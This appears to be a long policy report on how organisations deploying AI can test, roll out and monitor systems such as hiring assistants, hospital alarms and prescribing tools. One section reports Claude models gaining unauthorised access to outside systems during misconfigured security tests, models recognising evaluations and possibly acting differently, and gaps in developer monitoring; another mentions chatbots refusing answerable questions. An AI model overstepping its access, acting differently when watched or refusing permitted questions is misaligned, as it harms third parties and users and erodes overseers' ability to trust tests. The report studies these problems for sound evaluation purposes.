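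The software company may not know enough to write good instructions or warn an employer about its model's weaknesses, especially if it chose the model without much checking. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on ready-made models, surveyed another 86 practitioners and compared their concerns with 874 reported AI incidents. The developers generally knew what could go wrong, but their practice was weakest when they prepared a project and chose a model, and poor documentation was one obstacle. The study left out safety-critical fields, where stricter engineering rules already apply, so its findings fit ordinary business software best.

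### What usage policies ask of customers

Usage policies and licences mostly pass duties down the supply chain, with little information. Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 named CV screening as a high-risk use. It required customers to have a qualified professional review the output before anyone finalised a decision, and to disclose that they were using AI. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, without human review. Meta's acceptable-use policy for its Llama models, which anyone can download and run, required users to tell end users about known dangers of their systems. Companies revise these documents often, so a deployer has to check which version governs its contract.

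It can be unclear which uses such clauses cover. Anthropic explained in 2025 that its high-risk requirements applied when outputs reach consumers, not to uses between businesses, which leaves it unclear whether they cover a ranking that only a recruiter reads. The clauses are also hard to enforce, because the model company can see requests arriving but not whether a recruiter opened the rejected applications. And a policy can require a qualified reviewer without giving that reviewer any useful information, such as the model's error rate on CVs.

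### Thirty agents and what their makers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the public can find out about widely used AI agents. It covers 30 general-purpose products that work with little set-up, selected from 95 candidates. Twelve are chat applications such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, five are browser agents, and 13 are enterprise platforms where businesses build agents for their own workflows. The index has 45 fields for each agent, including price, underlying model, stop controls and outside testing. These were filled in using only public information and correspondence with developers, up to 31 December 2025.

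Eight of the fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them. Enterprise platforms, the products aimed most directly at deployers, had the highest share of missing entries at 66 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for browser agents and 44 per cent for chat applications.

| What a customer might look for | What the Index records for the 30 agents |
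|---|---|
| A system card (the developer's account of tests and risks) for the agent itself, not just its model | Published for 4 |
| Internal safety results | None disclosed for 25 |
| Third-party testing | Documented for 3, no information for 23 |
| Scores on capability benchmarks | Published for 9 |
| Traces of what the agent did | Detailed, with visible reasoning, for 10; summarised reasoning only for 6 |
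| Usage monitoring | None, or only a notice at the usage limit, for 12 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | Documented for 20; no documented option for 4 that act autonomously |
| Guardrails against harmful actions | None documented for 9 |

Disclosure varied widely between companies. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the products of Moonshot AI and Manus had it in one. Enterprise platforms tended to define safety as compliance and data security, and pointed to certificates such as SOC 2, an assurance standard for service companies. These certificates are useful to customers worried about leaks, but they don't show whether an agent does its job properly.

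Agent builders also often left safeguards to the customer. Consumer products usually had some safeguards built in, whereas platforms such as Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offered them as optional modules. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms described ways to set up guardrails but documented no sandboxing, which confines an agent to a sealed-off environment. Enterprise platforms also generally left customers to tell people they were dealing with an AI.

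HubSpot, a business software company, puts customers in this position with its Breeze Agents. Customers make agents by filling in templates instead of writing code. The platform automatically selects a model, always one of OpenAI's. The customer decides whether the agent needs approval before it acts. Approval is the default, but an agent that starts automatically, for instance when somebody changes a record, can work in the background without it.

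HubSpot can't anticipate every setting in which customers will use its Breeze agents. The customer knows its own data and workflow but can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product of the platform and the business user, neither of which fully controls or can see what the other contributes. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tried to break into the system, but publishes neither the method nor the results. Even from a full report, a customer couldn't learn how often its agent overwrites a correct record. However, Breeze mostly works on a company's internal databases and tools, which limits the damage it can do elsewhere.

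The Index probably makes the market look more secretive than it is to a large customer. Staufer and colleagues didn't test any agents, and a blank entry means only that they found no public information. A bank negotiating a big contract may see confidential test reports, though a forty-person firm that buys an agent online may have only public information. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23 per cent responded and four offered substantive comments. The Index also relies on documents in English and Mandarin, is now almost a year old, and excludes specialised products, so it contains no dedicated hiring assistant.

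### Safeguards in the app and in the developer interface

A developer's chatbot app may add standing instructions, filters and web search to the underlying model. Businesses usually reach the model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests, and some of the app's additions may be missing there. An employer that tries a model in the app and then buys a product built on the API may therefore have tested something different from what it bought.

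In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and others tested five models through their developer interfaces. Their account in the Las Vegas Sun warned that the interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covers a study that the Dewey Square Group ran for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. In October, 13.9 per cent of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Asked about Michigan's 4th congressional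 district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic responded that the nonprofit had done part of its research through the API, so some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the website and found the results similar. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because that comparison was an internal study.

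Deployers have reason to worry whichever side is right. If Anthropic is right, a county that builds a voter helpline on the API may lack protections that the app gives the public, and it would have to find out which ones to replace. If the nonprofit is right, the app's safeguards made little difference to the answers to these questions. The researchers also found that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, so a county would learn little from an average across all seven chatbots.

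A safeguard can be off without the developer noticing. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on the contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, notes that the company hadn't spotted the gap earlier. A customer would have even less chance of discovering that an upstream filter was off, especially if it blocks requests that the customer's staff never make.

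### The model may change after the test

Test results also go out of date. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions. If so, October's error rate of one in four no longer describes Copilot, and a deployer that rejected it because of that rate may have passed over a better product. Updates can also make a system worse at a particular customer's task, even when they improve it on average.

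Researchers at MIT collected 16 million chatbot responses about the 2024 US election, and Fortune (2025) reported that the models' associations between candidates and certain traits shifted over time. Campaign news could explain some of the shift, so the result is better evidence that answers change over time than that developers changed the models. If a hiring assistant started rejecting more people, an employer without a version history would likewise struggle to tell whether the model had changed.

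Model companies often let business customers stay on a dated version for a while, which keeps test results valid for longer, but they eventually retire old versions. The decision to stay on a version also belongs to whoever has the account with the model company, normally the software company. Because HubSpot picks the model, a customer that tests a Breeze agent in March could be using a different model in June without having changed any settings. In Colorado, the update notices that developers will have to send deployers should at least alert employers to test again.

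### Risks that local testing can hardly reach

Full documentation and a stable version would solve many of these problems, but a deployer could still do little to test for certain risks. Some models, for example, have dangerous capabilities, like skill at hacking or knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Measuring these takes specialists and often a version of the model without its usual safeguards, which ordinary customers don't have.

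The tests themselves can be hazardous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and later found the fourth while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan, and found no further cases as serious. A hospital has no good reason to run such tests, and it couldn't investigate on that scale if one went wrong.

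Hidden misalignment is harder still to detect. A misaligned model behaves in ways its developer didn't intend, and the misalignment is hidden if tests fail to reveal it. It may appear only in particular circumstances. An employer can notice bad rankings, but a year of good ones is little evidence of how an agent would behave with access to the payroll system, where nobody has yet observed it. Developers also struggle to detect it. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring doesn't cover every internal and external deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

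Good test results are less reassuring if the model can tell it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states examined transcripts of automated behavioural audits. In 43 per cent of them, the evidence suggested that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice. The share was between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models.

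These figures don't show that the model behaves worse outside tests. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, so readers don't know how far to discount the results. Deployers are in a weaker position than Anthropic because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so even a complete set of reasoning traces could fail to show it.

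Other harms are too rare for a single deployer to detect from its own cases. Suppose a fault in a hiring assistant wrongly rejects one applicant in 100,000. An employer with 2,000 applicants a year has about a 2 per cent chance of encountering the fault in that year, and would probably treat it as an isolated error. Across a thousand such employers, the same fault wrongly rejects about 20 people a year. As with the repeated rejections that worry Raman and colleagues, no single deployer would see the pattern. A shared fault could affect many deployers, since nearly all the agents in the Index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models.

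### How far outside evaluators get

Specialists with privileged access also find these risks hard to assess. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Its *Risk Report* (2026), which explains the rating, acknowledges that models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than the company believes. It adds that misalignment confined to particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

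METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which includes material missing from the public one. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

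Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Reassurance based on limited capabilities may not last long, since each new model is more capable than the one before.

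Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A deployer that read everything Anthropic published would have judged the monitoring too favourably and had no way to correct that judgement.

METR had far more access, including to extensive non-public data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. Even with this access, it reached no definite answer on whether those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research, though it thought this plausible.

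Other people could not fully check METR's work either. Anthropic redacted much of an accompanying study of how quickly it develops AI. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. Both reasons are plausible and would apply more strongly to a request from an ordinary customer.

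These reviews concern catastrophes, and they don't suggest that a hiring assistant built on Claude is likely to cause one. Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm is less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from its own internal use. If that is right, perfect monitoring by every deployer would still miss most of that risk.

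## How can a deployer test an AI system?

Deployers can find out whether a system does its job well enough in their own setting, though they can do little about hidden misalignment. The procedure is much the same for a hiring assistant, a hospital alarm and an airport chatbot. The deployer identifies what could go wrong and decides how to measure it, which cases to test, who will mark the answers and what the pass mark is. If the system passes, the deployer runs it for a while without acting on its output, then releases it in stages, keeps measuring, and switches it off if the results get bad enough.

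Singapore tried out the testing part of this procedure in 2025. Its Global AI Assurance Pilot matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had applications built on large language models. The AI Verify Foundation and its parent, a government agency called the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), organised the pilot. They required an outside firm to test the whole application, not just the underlying model.

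The pilot's organisers wanted to learn how participants chose and ran their tests, and did not ask to see the results. The pilot is therefore good evidence of what testing involves, but it doesn't show how well the applications performed. Outside specialists did the testing, so it also doesn't show that deployers could have done it alone. Five of the 17 participants counted as deployers were software companies that planned to install their products at business clients.

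### Choosing the risks and the measures

Participants found it hard to decide what to test. Published lists of AI risks are long, there are few precedents for automating this kind of work, and it isn't obvious what makes a paragraph of free text good enough. Some participants started from a full list of risks and rated each one for their application. Others, including Changi Airport, asked what mattered most to the organisation and the people affected. The foundation considers the second approach faster, although a deployer may later have to justify what it left out.

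Inaccuracy, which included incomplete and unstable answers, was a priority for 15 of the 17 applications. Nine deployers worried about breaking rules specific to their use, such as those on investment advice, and nine about unsafe content. Unfair bias was a priority for only five applications, including MIND Interview, a tool for screening job candidates. Its tester compared pass rates by sex, by race, and by sex and race together. The combined comparison is useful because a tool can be fair on average to women and to an ethnic minority, yet still reject too many women from that minority.

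A deployer's measure has to match the mistake that would do the most damage. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines that grew partly out of the pilot, uses hiring as an example. An employer who cares most about not missing deserving candidates needs a different measure from one who cares most about not letting unqualified ones through. The pilot's organisers make a similar point about medical summaries. A standard score may give every fact in a colonoscopy report equal weight, but a summary that gets the number of polyps wrong is of little use even if the rest is right.

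An AI system can also be too cautious. Changi Airport measured how many of its chatbot's refusals were to questions it should have answered. Without a measure like this, a chatbot could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

### Finding test cases

Participants rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to test for general problems such as toxic content or insecure code. Public benchmarks don't have questions about a particular bank's internal documents, so they can't show whether the bank's chatbot answers such questions correctly. Most pairs built test sets for the specific application, and 13 of the 17 said this was difficult.

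Past records are the obvious source of test cases, but they need preparation. Changi General Hospital had records for testing an application that summarises medical reports, but experts had to annotate them before a computer could mark the results. Where records were scarce, testers made up realistic cases. Guardrails AI invented types of airport visitor and used a model to generate many questions those visitors might ask. Resaro, testing an anti-money-laundering assistant, took 100 ordinary queries and introduced missing values and numerical errors. Other testers used adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, in which the tester tries to provoke a failure. One tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot reveal trade secrets.

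An employer can test a hiring assistant on last year's applications, but if it treats its recruiters' decisions as the correct answers, the assistant will score well by copying their mistakes and prejudices. The employer would do better to have two recruiters mark a sample again without seeing the earlier decisions or each other's marks. How often the two disagree also suggests how much agreement the employer can reasonably expect from software.

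IMDA recommends two tests for bias, which can give different results. Parity testing compares outcomes across groups, as the four-fifths rule does. Perturbation testing changes only one attribute, for instance by submitting the same CV under a man's name and a woman's. The employer can do this without knowing anything about its real applicants, and it needs fewer CVs because it compares each one with an altered copy. But a system that marks applicants down for career breaks could treat both versions identically and still reject more women than men, so an employer should do both tests if it can.

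### Marking the answers

The tester then needs a way to decide whether each answer is right. Simple code can check a date or an amount, but grading a summary or a piece of advice takes judgement. Human experts are slow and expensive, so many testers use another language model to grade these answers.

Most of the pilot's testers used both human reviewers and AI judges. Of the 17 applications, 13 used one method and 14 used the other, but the foundation's table and text disagree about which was which. People usually marked small, specialised tests, or a sample so that testers could compare the AI judge's marks with theirs. IMDA warns that AI judges can give different verdicts from one run to the next, may prefer longer answers, and can have the same weaknesses as the system under test.

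An AI judge can be right most of the time and still give a misleading error rate. Suppose a chatbot gets 2 per cent of its answers wrong. The judge catches 80 per cent of the wrong answers, but also marks 5 per cent of the correct ones as wrong. The measured error rate will be 6.5 per cent, more than three times the true figure, and about three quarters of the answers marked as wrong will be correct. The deployer can only discover this by having experts check a sample of answers, including some that the judge passed.

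Testers can sometimes avoid the problem by checking the steps inside an application. Changi General's application extracts facts from medical reports and recommends follow-up care based on a published guideline. Its tester, Softserve, compared the extracted facts with an expert's version, then ran those facts through the guideline's decision tree in ordinary code. If the final recommendation was wrong, the hospital could tell whether the application had misread the report or misapplied the guideline. This makes faults easier for deployers to diagnose, but only if the vendor lets them see the intermediate steps. Testers of four applications in the pilot complained that they couldn't see enough of these steps.

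### Setting a pass mark

IMDA advises organisations to set the pass mark before they test, so that they can't move it after seeing the result. For some failures, such as producing illegal content or dangerous advice about self-harm in answer to a known test question, the developer should fix the application and test again until there are none. In other cases, the deployer can compare the system with the staff who now do the work, the previous version or a competing product.

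Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing answers, and its default pass mark is 95 per cent safe responses. If an agency ran all of them, a chatbot could give 80 unsafe answers and still pass. Unsafe answers should be less common in ordinary use, because most members of the public aren't trying to provoke the chatbot. A single failure on a high-stakes question also triggers an investigation, whatever the overall score.

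IMDA also lets organisations adjust the mark after testing if they can justify it, for example because a later safeguard would catch the error. This is sensible for an honest deployer, but a deployer that has already announced its new system could use it to turn a fail into a pass. A dated record of the original mark and who approved the change would at least let an auditor see what happened.

### What the pilot took, and what followed

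Many of the pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, though a few needed hundreds of hours. The pairs spent so much of that time deciding what to test that they had little left for testing. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, while two used tens or even hundreds of thousands.

Apart from test data, the most common obstacles were technical access to the application and confidentiality, privacy or security restrictions, which each affected five applications. Four pairs struggled to get enough of their experts' time. Three had trouble repeating results because the same application gave different answers to the same question. Ten testers used their own proprietary platforms, which were hard to install inside a deployer's network in a few weeks. An ordinary deployer would probably have more trouble, because these deployers were volunteers with specialist help and support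 from a government agency.

The AI Verify Foundation reports that participants asked for common standards, accreditation of testers and cheaper tools. They have since got some of this. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) records that a permanent successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025. IMDA's draft Starter Kit covered four risks (made-up or inaccurate answers, undesirable content, data leaks and adversarial prompts), and the final version of January 2026 added bias in decisions.

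By May 2026 the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The Sandbox's latest cohort of 13 included an AI hiring agent and Jobstreet's tool for matching people to jobs. Singapore announced an accreditation programme for testing firms that month. Accreditation should help deployers that can't judge a tester's competence, though they will still have to supply the data and the experts.

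### How many cases are enough?

A few hundred cases can reveal a common fault, but not a rare one, and they may say little about a particular group of people. The arithmetic is easiest to see with a hospital alarm. Its sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition that it catches. Suppose the hospital expects a sensitivity of 90 per cent and wants to measure it to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. The usual formula is:

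n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here n is the number of true cases, p is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error. With p at 0.9 and d at 0.05, n is 138.3, so the hospital needs 139 patients who have the condition.

If 2 per cent of patients have the condition, the hospital must include about 6,950 patients to expect 139 cases. To get the same precision for a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, it needs about 69,500 patients, assuming the condition is equally common in that group. A hospital with 20,000 suitable patients a year would take about three and a half years to reach that number, and the vendor would probably have updated the model before then.

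A hospital can reduce these numbers by accepting a margin of 10 points, which requires only 35 true cases, or about 1,750 patients. If its records reliably show who had the condition, it can instead select 139 past cases directly, then measure false alarms on a separate sample of patients without the condition. Several hospitals could also pool their cases, although the resulting average may not hold at any one of them.

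The same problem affects the employer whose hiring assistant passed 20 of 100 men and 12 of 100 women. The ratio of 0.60 is well below four fifths. But with so few people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.31 to 1.16, so the data are compatible with both a severe bias against women and a slight advantage for them. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same pass rates, the interval narrows to between 0.49 and 0.74, and the employer can be fairly sure that the gap isn't due to chance. The result from the small sample is still a good reason to investigate, but it can't rule out chance, and a small firm may never have enough applicants to do so.

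Rare failures need a different calculation, because a test may not produce any. If a system fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3 ÷ n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the deployer can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 1 per cent, but can't conclude that it is zero.

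IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. A chatbot that gets all 50 right could still fail on up to 6 per cent of such questions. With 200, that limit falls to 1.5 per cent, which may be fine for questions about a retailer's refund policy but not for questions about medicine doses.

Deployers can easily underestimate how many trials they need to catch a very rare fault. If a system fails on 0.01 per cent of prompts, a deployer needs about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. With 10,000 prompts, the chance is only 63 per cent. A contribution to the pilot report by Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, wrongly says that about 10,000 prompts are enough for 99.99 per cent confidence, and IMDA repeats this in the Starter Kit.

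### When local results contradict the vendor's

Deployers don't always need large samples, because some systems do so much worse than advertised that a modest test would show it. The best-known example is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the health-records company Epic supplied to hundreds of American hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

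Epic's documents reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. At Michigan, the AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers tested, the model missed 67 per cent of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18 per cent of all stays. Only 12 per cent of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

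A hospital with 139 sepsis cases would have estimated the model's sensitivity at about 33 per cent, give or take 8 points. That estimate is rough, but it clearly shows that the model missed most cases. Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning hospitals do before they turn the model on. If so, Epic's published figures were also a poor guide to how the model would perform without tuning, and a hospital would still need a local test to know whether its own tuning had worked.

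It can also be hard to decide when to measure a system's performance. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues tested Epic's model at Michigan again. Its AUC was 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, the model did about as well as guessing. It had probably been relying on signs of the doctors' suspicions, such as the tests they ordered. A deployer should therefore test a system with only the information that will be available when someone needs its answer.

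A newer case is the AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Microsoft advertised that clinicians who used its scribe, DAX, reported saving five minutes per patient on average. For *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors at UCLA's health system to DAX, a rival called Nabla, or neither, and used computer records to measure the time they spent on notes. Nabla cut that time by 9.5 per cent compared with the control group. DAX cut it by 1.7 per cent, which could easily have been chance.

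The two figures for DAX measure slightly different things. Microsoft's came from clinicians' own estimates, while UCLA counted every visit, even though doctors used the scribes in only about a third of them. UCLA's figure is more useful to a buyer, because a hospital that pays for a licence gets the benefit averaged over all its doctors' visits.

### Running the system without acting on it

Tests on old cases can miss problems with live data, such as a field that arrives late or a document in an unexpected format. Before relying on the system, a deployer can run it on real work while staff carry on as if it weren't there. People can examine the system's outputs, but nobody acts on them. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a shadowing study.

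For the hiring assistant, recruiters would sort applications as usual for two or three months without seeing its scores, so no applicant would lose a job because of them. Someone else would compare the two sets of results at the end. The employer would learn how often the assistant's results differed from the recruiters', whether its pass rates varied between groups, and whether it worked on the CVs that people actually send.

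A silent trial works best when the deployer can learn the correct answer regardless of the system's output. A hospital, for example, can see whether a patient develops sepsis. But an employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed, so when the assistant and a recruiter disagree, the employer can't tell which was right. A silent trial also can't show how people will behave once they see the scores. Jabbour and colleagues recommend judging a system by its effect on the whole decision process, which means staff eventually have to start using it.

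A hospital should keep the results of its silent trial because it may not get such reliable figures again. Once an alarm is live, a doctor who responds to it may treat a patient early enough to prevent the condition, and the correct alarm will then look like a false one in the records.

### Releasing it in stages

Utah is trying a staged release with real patients. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began using AI there to prescribe acne creams and gels to adults without a doctor writing the prescription. Patients scan their faces and fill in a medical history, and the system scores the acne and chooses from eight medicines. Nolla built the system it runs, so it knows far more about the system than an ordinary deployer would, but others could copy the design of the release.

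Doctors check less as the number of patients grows. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10 per cent once a month. (Accounts differ a little. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* puts the second stage at about 500 patients, and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* counts prescriptions.)

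By the rule of three, if the physicians find no errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. After 500 patients without an error, the limit is 0.6 per cent. At that rate, 60 of the next 10,000 patients would get a wrong prescription, which may well be acceptable if the harm is redness and peeling, but not if the drug could cause serious harm.

These limits depend on assumptions that are unlikely to hold exactly. Patients have to be independent, and early patients have to be typical of later ones, but the first people to sign up for a new app may be younger or have simpler acne. The system also has to stay the same, so a major update should restart the count. Finally, reviewers have to notice every error. If they notice only half, the limits double to about 6 and 1.2 per cent. Reviewers may miss more errors if they see the AI's recommendation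 before forming their own view.

A total can also hide what happens with each medicine. If the first 100 patients were split evenly among the eight medicines, each would go to 12 or 13 people, and a medicine with no recorded errors could still have a true error rate of over 20 per cent. Doctronic, which renews existing prescriptions in another Utah pilot, has a better rule in this respect. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

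Nolla's reviewers will probably find some disagreements. The company says its system agreed with doctors in more than 96 per cent of cases in internal tests, which would mean up to four disagreements in the first 100 patients. Four would put the upper limit for the disagreement rate at about 9 per cent. Not every disagreement is an error, because two competent doctors may prefer different creams. Someone, preferably from outside the company, therefore has to decide which disagreements count as errors, ideally before seeing them.

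In a third Utah pilot, Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98 per cent agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000.

| Pilot | Physicians review before sending | They review afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month |
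| Legion, psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests, over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, over 99% agreement | Random monthly sample |
| Doctronic, general renewals | First 250 in each drug class | – | Random sample of about 10% |

A pass mark is better than a count of patients, because a count lets the system advance however badly it performs, unless somebody intervenes. But Legion's pass marks are less strict than they look. The system can disagree with physicians on four of the first 250 requests and still pass, and a system with a true disagreement rate of 3 per cent would pass about one time in eight. The 1,000 later reviews are a useful second check, but they take place after the prescriptions have gone out.

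### Monitoring, and when to stop

Monitoring is harder once doctors check only a sample. Suppose Nolla has 1,000 patients a month, its system makes one serious error, and a physician checks 100 prescriptions at random. The sample has a 90 per cent chance of missing the error. The pilot therefore also relies on other signals. Patients have weekly check-ins, and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that Nolla must tell the state about adverse events within 24 hours and disclose how often the AI agrees with the reviewing physicians.

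Nolla is largely monitoring itself. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring, but includes some checks. Nolla can't use its terms of service to exclude liability for harm caused by the AI's output, and it may share data with outside auditors vetted by the office. A physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board will also oversee the prescription reviews.

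A deployer should decide in advance what will make it withdraw a system, for the same reason that it sets the pass mark before testing. It is hard to choose a trigger that responds to real faults but not to chance. Suppose the employer's hiring assistant passes 20 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women in the long run, and 100 of each apply every month. In about one month in five, the women's pass rate will fall below four fifths of the men's by chance. If the employer suspends the tool each time, its recruiters will soon stop taking the suspensions seriously.

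Over a full year, with 1,200 men and 1,200 women, the chance of a false alarm of this kind is well under 1 per cent. But if the employer waits a year to act, an unfair tool could keep rejecting women all that time. The employer could have a recruiter reread the rejected applications after a bad month, and suspend the tool if the running total over several months is bad. If the gap is very large, the employer should suspend the tool without waiting for the total.

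Other triggers don't need statistics. One serious injury may be enough to stop a medical system while someone investigates. If the vendor changes the underlying model, the deployer should go back to silent running, or at least repeat its main tests, before relying on the new version. It should do the same if the logs stop arriving, because it can no longer tell how the system is performing.

Each trigger also needs a named person with the authority to act on it, and the deployer needs another way to get the work done. An employer that has let most of its recruiters go can't easily switch off its AI hiring assistant, even if the monthly figures reach a trigger.

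## Can the people assigned to oversee AI catch its mistakes?

People who oversee AI systems catch some mistakes, but in several experiments they missed more than they caught. Their success depends on how visible the mistakes are, how often they occur, and how much time and freedom the deployer gives them.

### What an overseer needs

The EU AI Act will require overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In practice, a recruiter who checks the hiring assistant's rejections needs time to read the CV and not just the score, information about where the assistant tends to fail, the skill to recognise a good candidate without its help, and the freedom to overrule it without getting into trouble for slowing things down.

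*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) explains that Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly. An auditor could turn this into a checklist, but a recruiter using AI to screen applicants could satisfy every item and still miss most of the system's errors.

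*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that oversight usually falls to experts in the field or people trained to detect AI failures, and that automation can erode people's skills. A recruiter who has let software do the first screening of applicants for two years, for example, may no longer do it well.

Finally, she has to be able to recognise the mistake. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about legal AI, distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A lawyer can look up a citation that the AI invented. But nothing in a draft points to the precedent it left out, so the lawyer can find the gap only by redoing the research. Similarly, a recruiter reading the assistant's shortlist may spot an unqualified person on it, but she won't spot the good candidate who is missing.

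### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

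When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated most of these mammograms incorrectly. The figures are a poor guide to error rates in practice, because the researchers made up the AI's suggestions and a hospital would probably soon stop using a real product that was wrong this often.

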